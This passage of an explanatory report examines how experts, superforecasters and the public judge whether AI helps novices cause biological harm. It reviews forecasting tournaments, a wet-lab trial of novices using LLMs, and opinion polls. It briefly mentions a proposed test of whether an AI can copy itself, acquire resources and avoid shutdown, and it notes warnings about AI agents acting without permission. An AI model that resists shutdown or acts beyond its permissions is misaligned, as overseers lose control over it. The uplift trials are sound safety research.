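The 3% is therefore not a forecast of what untrained people will do. The forecasts for smaller attacks come closer. The experts expected two attacks by non-state actors and the superforecasters expected one, and both groups expected attacks to become more frequent than in the past. But non-state actors can include teams of trained scientists, and the question did not separate such teams from novices.

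### Reasoning from base rates and from mechanisms

The teams' shared pages show how people arrived at numbers like these. Some started from base rates and others from mechanisms.

For natural pandemics, most teams started from a historical rate of about 0.3% to 0.35% a year for pandemics that kill more than 1% of humanity, which implies a 20% to 24% chance of one by 2100. They raised this estimate to account for travel, ageing populations and changes in land use, and lowered it to account for vaccines, antibiotics and disease surveillance. The superforecasters' median of 3.63% is about a sixth of the historical figure, while the experts' 8.14% is more than a third of it. Superforecasters moved further from the base rate than experts did, despite their reputation for staying close to base rates, apparently because they trusted modern medicine more.

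Forecasters had no such agreed starting point for deliberate attacks. They disagreed about whether to count only confirmed, successful attacks or also suspected attacks, failed attempts, and cases in which someone would have used a weapon if they had been able to get one. Most counted only events that met the question's definition, which gave a base rate of zero for most types of attack. Even a count of zero can be disputed. Williams mentions a suggestion that the siege of Caffa, a port in Crimea, brought plague to Europe in the 1340s. That would make the siege a biological attack that led to many millions of deaths, but several sources doubt that it did much to start the Black Death.

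A record of zero also doesn't mean that the risk is zero. A standard formula, Laplace's rule of succession, treats every possible yearly risk as equally likely at the outset. After N years without an event, it gives the chance of at least one in the next M years as

M ÷ (N + M + 1).

Under Laplace's rule of succession, a forecaster who counts 50 years without an attack gets a 35% chance (28 ÷ 79) of at least one in the 28 years from 2022 to 2050. Counting 500 such years gives about 5% (28 ÷ 529). The first estimate is almost certainly too high, because the rule initially gives substantial weight to very large yearly risks. But the second relies on centuries in which nobody knew what a virus was. The historical record can't show which period to use, so even a forecaster who relies on base rates needs some view of what makes attacks possible.

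Forecasters who reasoned from mechanisms talked mostly about technology. Most teams expected pathogens to become easier to make or alter, so more people could create a dangerous one. Several thought that creating such a pathogen would be easier than defending against it. Others doubted that anyone could easily make a virus both deadly and contagious enough. One forecaster pointed out that people also disagreed about whether an attacker who had such a virus could use it successfully. The tournament ended about a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so these arguments were about biotechnology in general and not about chatbots that advise beginners.

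Thinking about mechanisms can also lower an estimate. Many forecasters questioned motive, asking why anyone would choose a biological weapon when it is expensive, hard to develop and impossible to aim, and when guns, poisons and bombs are available. Others replied that a state without nuclear weapons might want a biological weapon as a deterrent, that a group hoping to kill everyone would not need to aim, and that technology could lower the cost.

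Base rates can't reflect a new technology until someone has used it to cause harm. Detailed attack scenarios can also mislead, because they tend to become more convincing as they gain steps, even though each step is another point at which the attack could fail.

### Why so few people changed their minds

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither experts nor superforecasters materially shifted the other group's views in four months of discussion. The gap widened on extinction from engineered pathogens, one of the questions that nobody debated. Between the two surveys, the superforecasters' median estimate fell about tenfold, while the experts' rose slightly. The same changes appear among people who answered both surveys, so the departure of many experts does not explain them.

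Karger and colleagues reason that the participants' failure to influence each other would be puzzling if they were ideal reasoners who weighed every clue, but less so if they were ordinary people who looked for evidence that they were right, and did so more freely when no result would soon show they were wrong. In support of the second explanation, Karger and colleagues found that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. These people also overestimated how worried the other participants were about the long run.

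This evidence is suggestive, but someone who sincerely expects AI to become dangerous after 2040 would make unremarkable forecasts for 2024 too. The evidence also covers only the most worried participants, although the unworried ones were just as hard to persuade.

Some participants blamed the format. In the discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, one recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast, then often waiting more than a week for any feedback, by which time they had forgotten the details. This participant had about a dozen teammates, most of them anonymous. Another participant doubted that comment threads were adequate and had wanted to set up calls. A third suspected that strong team identities had made people stubborn. Commenters also noted that 51% of all the experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so many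 of the planned debates may have had few experts left.

Participants who gave high risk estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for biology and nuclear war. A general belief about how fragile the world is could explain this pattern, as could membership of a community that worries about all three risks, but knowledge of viruses can't. About 42% of the experts had attended an Effective Altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

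The participants who best predicted others' forecasts gave lower estimates of every risk. The organisers hoped this skill might be an early sign of who can forecast the distant future reliably. But people often assume that others think as they do, so anyone whose views were close to the majority's would have predicted others' forecasts well without special insight.

### A longer argument about AI

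If the tournament failed to change minds because people engaged too little, a smaller and more intensive project might do better. The institute tried this in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It published the results in March 2024. The project covered extreme risk from AI in general, so its percentages don't measure whether novices can obtain dangerous capabilities.

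*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a project with 11 "skeptics", nine of them superforecasters, and 11 "concerned" participants, all of them specialists. Members of the wider Effective Altruism community and staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, referred the concerned participants. Over eight weeks, both groups read background material, argued online and on video calls, and made forecasts. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on these tasks, compared with 31 for the median concerned participant.

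Sceptical and concerned participants forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover for at least a million years. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. That fall was partly due to outside events, as three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public were paying more attention to AI after the release of GPT-4.

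By the end, each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was probably not the main reason they disagreed. Rosenberg and colleagues then looked for a nearer-term event that would settle part of the dispute. Participants estimated how likely each candidate question was to resolve "yes" and what they would believe after either answer. In one of the report's illustrations, a person who starts at 25% gives an event a 20% chance. Their estimate would fall to 6.2% if the event happened and rise to 29.7% if it didn't. Weighted by their probabilities, the two later estimates average to the original 25% (20% × 6.2% + 80% × 29.7%), as the coherence rule requires. The further apart the two later estimates are, the more the person expects to learn from the answer.

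The best question for narrowing the disagreement between the groups was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar body would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For a typical pair of one sceptic and one concerned participant, learning the answer would reduce the gap by about 5% on average, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

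In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, an interview with the institute's research director, Karger explains part of the reason. The sceptics gave such a finding about a 1% chance. It would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%, but so unlikely an increase adds almost nothing to the average. The result also depends on measuring the gap in percentage points. If the concerned participant stayed at 25%, the sceptic's move to 1% would narrow the gap by only 0.9 percentage points, but it would reduce the ratio between their estimates from 250 to 25.

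The groups were much closer about the more distant future. Both thought AI would very likely outperform humans at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100 (90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned group). The sceptics saw a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that at least one of several terrible outcomes, including extinction and a halving of the population, would occur within the next thousand years. But the median year in which they expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the sceptics.

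Rosenberg and colleagues trace much of the remaining disagreement to different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many steps. The concerned participants started from cases in which the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, had led to the extinction of others. This resembles the tournament's dispute over biological attacks, in which some people reasoned from past events and others from what was becoming possible.

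Small changes of mind are common in projects of this kind. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports a survey of scholars who had worked with their opponents. About 34% described some change in belief, 24% described none, and another 41% said the answer was complicated. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) later interviewed 21 AI specialists and three superforecasters to find more informative questions, and produced 75.

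It is easier to settle whether novices can do laboratory work than whether AI will destroy humanity. The sceptics said real demonstrations would sway them more than theory, and a laboratory trial can provide one within weeks. Forecasters' estimates moved closer together after they learned the results of such a trial.

### Whose short-run forecasts were better

The review *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* found few studies of whether superforecasters predict better than specialists. In the best of them, forecasters and health professionals performed about equally well. The review also examines the popular claim that superforecasters beat intelligence analysts by 30%, and attributes part of that advantage to how the researchers combined the forecasts.

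In September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored forecasts on 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. Superforecasters and experts working in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups of tournament participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that chance could easily explain. Educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

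The two groups tied overall, but their results differed by subject. Both underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters by more. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
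| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, and the experts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts had also expected faster change in AI than the superforecasters did, but there it made their forecasts more accurate.

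The typical participant also failed to beat two simple methods, assuming that nothing would change and extending the existing trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median was still no more accurate than extending the trend. The simple methods had an advantage because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or rare events that did not happen.

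That advantage limits what the check can show about biology. The 38 questions included some on biological weapons, but the institute's summary doesn't give separate scores for them. When no attack happens, a person who gave it a 1% chance scores barely better than one who gave it 5%. The errors on AI are more relevant to the dispute about barriers. People who expect AI to improve slowly will probably also expect it to give novices little help. Participants in the institute's later survey on biological risk made the same mistake about the virology test.

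Participants' accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-run risk, so the results give little reason to prefer either the experts' 3% or the superforecasters' 0.8%. More questions will resolve in 2030, including how many international public health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths will have occurred by then. Both groups forecast about two, so the answer will do little to show which group forecasts better.

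## Forecasts checked against laboratory trials

A laboratory trial can show within months how well untrained people do with AI, whereas nobody can yet tell whose forecast of an engineered pandemic was right. In 2025, a group of 77 specialists and superforecasters predicted the outcome of Active Site's trial. They were judging the skill barrier and did not have to consider motive or human survival, which complicated the forecasts to 2100.

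### How the trial worked

Active Site recruited 153 people in the Boston area who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the main laboratory techniques. According to *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 81% were undergraduates and half came from biological fields. Many still had classroom knowledge of biology that most of the public lacks.

The participants worked alone for 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, including o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4. The models ran without the filters that normally block hazardous biological questions, so those filters can't explain the result. Everyone had four hours of training in using LLMs before being assigned to a group. Software restricted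 the internet-only group's access to LLMs, and only four of its members later reported occasionally using AI.

Together, the five tasks modelled a viral reverse genetics workflow, which reconstructs a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were cell culture, a DNA task and the production of a harmless virus. The other two were a pipetting warm-up and a measurement task. Participants received goals but no instructions. They had to work out a method, choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones, and decide when to try again. Scientists who didn't know which group a sample came from judged whether it met the standard.

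The researchers registered their main outcome, completion of all three core tasks, before the trial began, so they could not switch to a more striking measure afterwards. Earlier hands-on studies were much smaller or shorter. For example, a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory had ten participants and found no significant effect.

### What nine successes can rule out

Four people with LLMs (5.2%) and five with the internet only (6.6%) completed the core tasks. Two more successes in the LLM group would have put it ahead. The LLM group's success rate was 0.79 times that of the internet-only group, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The main result is therefore compatible with LLMs reducing novices' chances of success to about a quarter or increasing them more than two and a half times.

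The researchers had planned for much higher success rates, 18.8% without LLMs and 40.4% with them. At the rates they observed, a trial of this size would detect a doubling of the odds of success (from a 6.6% success rate to about 12%) only about 36% of the time, and a tripling (to about 17%) about 73% of the time.

The trial gives better evidence about how many novices succeed than about the ratio between the groups. If mid-2025 LLMs had enabled a quarter of such novices to finish the core tasks in eight weeks, about 19 of the 77 should have finished. Only four did, which is far too few to plausibly be due to chance.

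The separate tasks produced more successes to compare. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives these rates.

| Task | Internet only | With LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| Pipetting (warm-up) | 78% | 82% |
| Cell culture (core) | 55% | 69% |
| DNA task (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Virus production (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measurement | 7% | 10% |

If success on each core task were independent of the others, multiplying the success rates would give 1% to 2% of participants completing all three. In fact, 5% to 7% did, so people who completed one task tended to complete the others. A few unusually able novices produced the main result, and much depended on which group they were randomly assigned to.

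The clearest sign that LLMs helped was in cell culture. In the full groups, the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (P = 0.059). Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% succeeded with LLMs and 62.5% without, a statistically significant difference (P = 0.025). The LLM group also succeeded about six days earlier. But the researchers tested several tasks separately, which made it more likely that at least one result would look significant by chance.

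The researchers pooled all five tasks in a statistical model that allowed for differences between tasks and between people. They estimated that LLMs make success on a typical task of this kind about 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the true effect is positive. At 1.42, if 12% of people complete a task without AI, 17% would complete it with AI. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it is weaker evidence than the registered outcome, but it uses far more of the data.

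They also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the LLM group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than 22 separate tests would give, because anyone who reaches a late step in a task has already passed the earlier ones. The most likely interpretation is that LLMs helped people start and get further, but had little effect on how many finished in the time available.

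The internet-only group's results bear on the older argument that novices need an in-person teacher to acquire tacit knowledge. Cell culture depends on sterile handling and on recognising by eye whether cells are healthy, skills that people traditionally learn from a mentor. The researchers had expected it to be difficult, yet more than half of the novices without AI succeeded. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single LLM. Some knowledge that is hard to convey in writing may be easier to learn from video, which weakens the argument. The low success rates on the DNA and virus tasks show that other parts of the work remained hard.

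### What the forecasters had expected

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists before the trial results were known. The table compares the median forecasts that Parry and colleagues report with the actual results. The differences and ratios are calculated from the medians.

| | Internet only | With LLMs | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
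| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | +15 points | 2.25 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | +8 points | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | +10 points | 1.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 points | 0.8 |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the superforecasters and the virologists.

Virologists made the largest errors about how many novices would succeed. Their median forecasts were more than four times the actual rate for the internet-only group and almost eight times the rate for the LLM group. Yet their medians imply the smallest uplift ratio, 1.3, which is the closest to the observed 0.8. A ratio between two medians, like the fivefold figure from the 2025 survey, may not match the ratio a typical respondent had in mind. Virologists and superforecasters expected LLMs to add similar amounts, 10 and 8 percentage points. The superforecasters did better mainly because they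 more accurately estimated how novices would do without AI.

Virologists gave the highest forecasts, although they should have given the lowest if practical experience makes people aware of difficulties that others overlook. Perhaps they had forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner, an error that psychologists have studied in other skills. They may also have pictured their own students, who have a supervisor to ask and a written protocol to follow. Someone with the virologists' median view would think that AI adds little because the skill barrier was already low, a very different reason for doubting uplift from Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's.

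The forecasters' clearest mistake was overestimating how well people would do with LLMs. If the true success rate with LLMs had been 27%, the chance of four or fewer successes among 77 people would have been less than one in a million. Even at the superforecasters' 16%, so few people would have succeeded in only about one trial in 280. The overall median forecast of 12% for people without LLMs was not clearly wrong, because at that rate five or fewer of the 76 people would still have succeeded in about one trial in eleven.

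The differences between groups of forecasters are much less certain. Parry and colleagues compared virologists with everyone else and found P = 0.065 for the LLM forecast and P = 0.179 for the internet-only forecast. When they compared superforecasters with the two expert groups combined, the values were 0.239 and 0.727. None of the four is below the usual threshold of 0.05. These were t-tests, which compare means, so a few very high or low answers could hide a difference between medians.

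Parry and colleagues also used a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws new samples from the existing respondents, to check how much the results depend on who happened to take part. In more than 75% of the draws, superforecasters had the lowest medians, followed by biosecurity experts and then virologists. Parry and colleagues call this order robust, but it changed in up to a quarter of the draws, and the survey had only 17 virologists. The evidence that virologists are worse judges of novices is therefore suggestive at best.

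Parry and colleagues also scored everyone on 12 questions whose answers were known. The top fifth consisted of ten superforecasters, five biosecurity experts and no virologists. All 12 questions concerned one trial, so anyone who correctly guessed that novices would struggle had an advantage on many of them.

### From laboratory skill to the risk of an outbreak

The same forecasters estimated the chance that, in 2028, people would accidentally or deliberately cause an outbreak that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage. The median estimate was 0.3%, but the middle half of the estimates ranged from 0.005% to 1%.

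Three months later, 65 of the 77 learned the trial's results and answered again. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it, and the median fell to 0.2%. The median also fell among the 15 people who had predicted the trial best, from 0.18% to 0.10%, even though their expectations had been nearly right.

Parry and colleagues found that respondents cut their forecasts of novices' ability to reconstruct a virus much more sharply than their forecasts of an outbreak. The change in the outbreak forecasts was small for such a surprising trial result. That is reasonable if most of the danger comes from accidents, trained people or states, or if respondents expected AI to be much better in 2028 than in 2025.

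The estimates also became much less spread out. But respondents had seen each other's forecasts as well as the trial's results, so some may simply have moved towards the group, as in a Delphi study. The narrowing still contrasts with the XPT, where months of debate hardly brought experts and superforecasters closer together.

Forecasters also estimated the risk of an outbreak under different results from a repeat of the trial with newer models. The median estimate was 0.3% if only 5% of the novices completed the core tasks, 0.7% if 25% of those with LLMs did, and 1.3% if 50% did. Each additional 10 percentage points of success added about 0.2 percentage points of risk. A rough extrapolation from these medians to zero successes gives a risk of about 0.2%, which suggests that the forecasters attributed most of the present danger to something other than novices with chatbots.

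The 0.3% is also well below the 1.5% that experts in the 2025 survey forecast if AI matched top virologists on a written test, which it had since done. However, the two numbers come from different panels. The 1.5% was the median of 46 experts, while 30 of the 77 later respondents were superforecasters. The later group had also seen AI reach that level without an obvious disaster.

The later question also defined the outbreak more broadly, counting outbreaks that did $1 trillion in damage even with fewer deaths. This should have raised the estimate, which makes the gap more puzzling.

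### Trials of written work

Zhang and colleagues tested novices on computer-based tasks with much the same models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. Their headline figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio. Accuracy rose about 3.5-fold, from about 5% to just over 17%. This is a large gain, but more than 80% of the answers were still wrong.

Novices' gain from LLMs varied between tests. On the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), the troubleshooting benchmark from the 2025 survey, novices scored 5.1% without LLMs and 27.7% with them, while experts scored 22.2%. On a test about human pathogens, novices scored 10.4% without LLMs and 41.3% with them, while experts scored 31.0%. Experts scored higher than novices with LLMs on a molecular biology test, 32.5% to 25.3%.

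LLMs gave no advantage on one long virology problem, where novices scored 53.4% with them and 58.2% without. Zhang and colleagues had given everyone the scientific paper the problem was based on, and they think this made the task one of reading rather than finding information. If they are right, part of the uplift elsewhere came from finding the right source quickly. But some models refused to answer parts of this problem, and the researchers had accidentally left out a section of the instructions, so this result is weak evidence on its own.

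Novices using LLMs often did worse than the LLMs did alone. On the molecular biology test, the best model scored 49.2% by itself, nearly twice the 25.3% scored by novices with LLMs. Novices who said they were completely certain of an answer were right about 45% of the time with LLMs and 35% of the time without, so they were very overconfident in both cases, though less so with LLMs.

The design is also limited because the pooled result combines two quite different experiments. The ten participants without a technical background did the written tests, alternating between working with and without LLMs. Each therefore served as their own comparison, but one person's habits could affect many answers. The other 47 did the longer coding problems, usually one each.

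Trials with trained biologists have also measured written work. In 2026, Anthropic reported a trial with 33 biologists with doctorates as part of its testing of Claude Mythos Preview. On written plans for hazardous virology work, participants with AI scored 0.64 out of 1 and those with only the internet scored 0.37, a significant difference. No plan was fully workable. In 2024, OpenAI ran a similar trial of GPT-4 with 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. The gains were small and not significant, though the biologists' gain in accuracy was about three times the students'. The models and tasks differed too much to show a precise trend, but both trials suggest that AI may help skilled people at least as much as novices.

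Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that, in research by the UK's AI Security Institute, AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recovering a virus as they were with the internet alone. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that protocols written by models have proved feasible in a wet lab, and that models are up to 90% better than human experts at helping with troubleshooting. A protocol that works in a laboratory is better evidence than a high test score, but it doesn't show that the novice who wrote it could carry it out.

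The institute also stated that novices "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" with an LLM. This is consistent with Active Site's results, in which four novices with LLMs succeeded at hard tasks. But five novices without LLMs also succeeded, so the statement alone is not evidence of uplift.

### Which trials each side cites

People who think AI has lowered the barrier usually cite tests and written work. Zhang and colleagues conclude that LLMs may be weakening one of the main historical obstacles to biological weapons, the need for "specialized expertise and tacit technical knowledge". They cite Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book on that obstacle's importance, but she would be unlikely to accept a computer-based test as a measure of tacit knowledge. Scale AI, where several of the researchers worked, introduced the study by suggesting that an LLM can sometimes compress years of biological study into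 hours.

People who think the barrier is still high cite Active Site's trial. Its researchers argue that strong results on knowledge tests may overstate how much AI helps in a physical laboratory. A member of the team, writing for METR (2026), says the trial's result suggests that the risk from current AI was lower than most experts had inferred from benchmarks.

Each side is right about what its preferred trial measured. The trials used similar models, so their results can't differ mainly because one tested older AI. The difference could come from manual skill, the number of consecutive steps that must succeed, or novices' inability to recognise bad advice. Someone whose score on troubleshooting questions rises from 5% to 28% has improved greatly, but would still fail at most projects that depended on several correct answers.

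Which kind of trial to use also depends on what a decision-maker needs to know. Companies have days or weeks to decide whether to release a model, and a benchmark can give a result in that time. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, high scores influenced developers' decisions to add more safeguards. Adding safeguards can be sensible without evidence of successful lab work, because a company that waits for such evidence may act too late. But the same scores don't prove that untrained people can already make a virus.

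The organizations behind these studies have different interests in the results. SecureBio created the VCT and helped run the computer-based trial, so it has a stake in whether such tests are seen as evidence about danger. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, helped fund the laboratory trial and had a representative on its advisory board, although funders had no authority over the design. Developers may welcome evidence that their models are less dangerous than experts feared. Random assignment and blind judging make it harder for these interests to influence the counts, but no harder for them to influence how people interpret the counts.

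### Wrong advice or unskilled hands

A novice can fail because the advice was wrong or because they couldn't carry it out. The distinction matters for predicting how much newer models will help novices, since better AI can correct bad advice more easily than poor pipetting technique.

Sixty people with LLMs requested materials for the DNA task, and in the trial's first analysis the researchers counted 56 of them as having requested the right ones. Only 12 completed the task, so most of the others appeared to have failed at the practical work.

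*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a later analysis by SecureBio and RAND, reviewed the participants' notebooks and conversations. Many of the 56 had requested several materials, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. In their final attempts, 27 of the 60 used the wrong materials and another four used the wrong method. Of the remaining 29 people, who could have succeeded, 12 did. This gives a success rate of 41% for the practical part, compared with 21% (12 of 56) under the original count.

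Participants could choose the materials entirely on a computer, but Rodriguez and colleagues found that the LLMs often gave incorrect advice about this step. Joe Torres, one of the researchers who ran the trial, told the Hindustan Times that LLMs would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". The DNA task was also the only one of the five on which the LLM group did worse than the internet-only group. Part of the gap between benchmark scores and laboratory results therefore came from models failing at the kind of knowledge work that benchmarks are supposed to measure.

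If better advice had led all 31 people who chose wrongly to choose correctly, and 41% of them had then succeeded, there would have been about 13 more successes. The total would have been 25 out of 77, or 32%, compared with 18% in the internet-only group. This estimate is probably too high, because people who chose correctly may also have been better at lab work. It also covers only one of the three core tasks, and even with LLMs only 18% of participants produced the virus.

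Some participants may not have used the models as effectively as they could have. Forty percent of the LLM group never uploaded an image, although images might have helped with troubleshooting. But participants who used LLMs more, or uploaded more images, did not do significantly better at cell culture. Novices may have needed to know which questions to ask, as one expert interviewed by 80,000 Hours had suggested.

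Between the second and eighth weeks, people with LLMs came to think the models were less helpful than they had first believed. People without LLMs increasingly believed the models would have helped them, though they had never tried using that help. The two groups reported similar effort and frustration, so the LLM users' disappointment probably wasn't just a reaction to hard work.

### What newer models might change

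Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that held participants back and handle poorly worded questions better. They expect that future trials could find greater uplift. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, written for SecureBio, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that the simplest routes to misuse require only basic laboratory skills, so societies should not rely on inexperience for protection. The high success rate in cell culture supports their argument for one such skill, but the results for the other core tasks are a reason to doubt that all the necessary skills are so easy to acquire.

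Current models have trouble with the judgments that laboratory work demands. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave AI agents the records of 20 real research projects up to a point where the scientists had to decide what to do next. The best agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria, which were based on the laboratory's decision. They interpreted past experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. A one-sentence hint often showed that they had the relevant knowledge, but a novice would be unlikely to know which hint to give. However, the records came from drug discovery and genomics, where choosing the next experiment may be harder than following an established method. The laboratory's decision also may not have been the only good one.

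OpenAI has built a test from 100 routine laboratory tasks for similar reasons. *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* points out that earlier benchmarks use charts and images selected for scientific papers, whereas everyday work involves failed experiments, unclear images and conflicting observations. Tests like these may narrow the gap between benchmarks and laboratory work, but none of them measures how well a novice can carry out physical laboratory tasks.

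As of early November 2026, nobody appears to have published a wet-lab trial of novices using that year's models. Such trials are slow compared with the pace of model releases. According to METR, four new frontier models came out while Active Site's participants were at work. The trial cost $1.9 million and occupied a four-person team for more than a year. The VCT cost an estimated $0.4 million, but LAB-Bench, another biology benchmark, cost $2.9 million. METR's author therefore sees the shortage of people who can run trials as a bigger obstacle than money. The author proposes running a large trial about every six months to check whether the quicker tests still predict anything useful.

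After learning the 2025 results, Parry and colleagues' respondents forecast what a repeat of the trial would find. Their median forecast was that 7% of novices with LLMs would complete the core tasks in 2026, rising to 11% in 2030. They made these forecasts before Rodriguez and colleagues had shown how often bad advice led participants to use the wrong materials. If 25% succeeded in a 2026 trial, forecasters would have first overestimated AI's help in the laboratory and then, after seeing the result, underestimated how fast it would improve.

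## What opinion polls show about the public

Pollsters usually ask whether people are worried about AI or whether something bad could happen, and the public can look alarmed or calm depending on the question. Pollsters rarely ask people for a numerical estimate, whereas the forecasters who followed Active Site's trial had to estimate how many untrained people would succeed.

Being concerned about an event, believing it could happen, and estimating its probability are different. A homeowner may worry a great deal about fire, know that one could start any night, and still put the chance of a fire this year at 1 in 500. Concern depends on how bad an outcome would be as well as how likely it is. Almost anything could happen, so a person can agree that an event could happen and still think it very unlikely. Only the homeowner's probability estimate can be compared with a forecaster's.

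Percentages also mean different things in polls and forecasts. In a poll, 27% usually means that 27 in every 100 people gave a certain answer, while in a forecast it means that the forecaster gives the event a 27% chance of happening. If 27% of the public call a disaster likely, the typical person may still think it very unlikely.

### How worried people are

Concern about AI is widespread in the United States, where pollsters conducted most of these surveys. Verasight's *Americans are concerned about AI-enabled cyberattacks* (2025) reports that 85% of 1,509 adults surveyed between 30 July and 4 August 2025 were concerned about cyberattacks using AI. The survey offered three degrees of concern ("extremely", "very" and "somewhat") but only one answer for no concern ("not at all"), so even a slight worry counted towards the 85%. 58% of respondents were "extremely" or "very" concerned.

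*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a more recent Quinnipiac University Poll published on 30 September, found that 38% of American adults were very concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival and another 35% were somewhat concerned. The university published the poll after a series of warnings about AI agents acting without permission, and those warnings may have raised the numbers.

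Quinnipiac also asked whether people worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity or autonomous AI agents harming it. Fifty-two percent chose humans, 33% chose AI agents, 2% volunteered that neither would do harm, and 12% gave no opinion. The 33% leaves out people who fear both but fear human misuse more. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) describes a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults, conducted from 16 to 18 September, that covered the two fears separately. Most respondents worried that AI would act on its own to harm people, and even more worried that people would use it to harm others.

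These two polls come closest to asking about misuse, but neither specifies who would misuse AI. The "humans" in Quinnipiac's question could be terrorists, fraudsters, a foreign army or the people who run AI companies. In the same poll, 74% of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of those companies, so some may well have been thinking of them. People can fear how a powerful company will use AI without believing that a chatbot can give a beginner the skills of a virologist.

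Answers in people's own words are better evidence that misuse is on their minds, because the pollster has not suggested it. The polling firm Civiqs surveyed more than 10,000 Americans between April and August 2025 and found that two thirds did not trust AI to be safe (*Public Perceptions of AI*, 2025). Their main reasons for calling it unsafe were inaccurate information, malicious use by bad actors, and too little control and regulation. But "bad actors" is vague, and someone worried about fake videos would use the same words as someone worried about anthrax.

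People also see less danger to themselves than to the country. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports on a survey of 2,519 adults in October 2025. Asked to rate how risky AI would be on a five-point scale, 49% chose one of the top two points for society, 35% for the average American and 24% for themselves. Someone thinking of a pandemic would have little reason to rate the risk to themselves lower, so many respondents were probably thinking of harms that affect only some people, such as fraud or job loss. The survey's description of AI may have encouraged this by mentioning self-driving cars and music recommendations, though it also mentioned military uses.

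Polls can also measure concern about AI by asking voters which issues matter most to them. The online magazine The Argument polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) reports that 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters polled thought extinction likely and did not name AI.

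That leaves about 2% of voters who both thought extinction likely and named AI, or roughly one in 14 of those who thought it likely. Among everyone else, about one in 18 named AI (4 ÷ 73). These figures are approximate because of rounding, but believing that AI would probably end humanity seems to have made little difference to whether a voter treated it as a priority.

Jain argues that the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see its effects in their own lives. Some may also have expected extinction in the distant future, or thought that no politician could prevent it. The title's claim that these voters "don't care" goes further than the evidence, because a person can worry about AI and still put food prices and health care first.

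### What people think could happen

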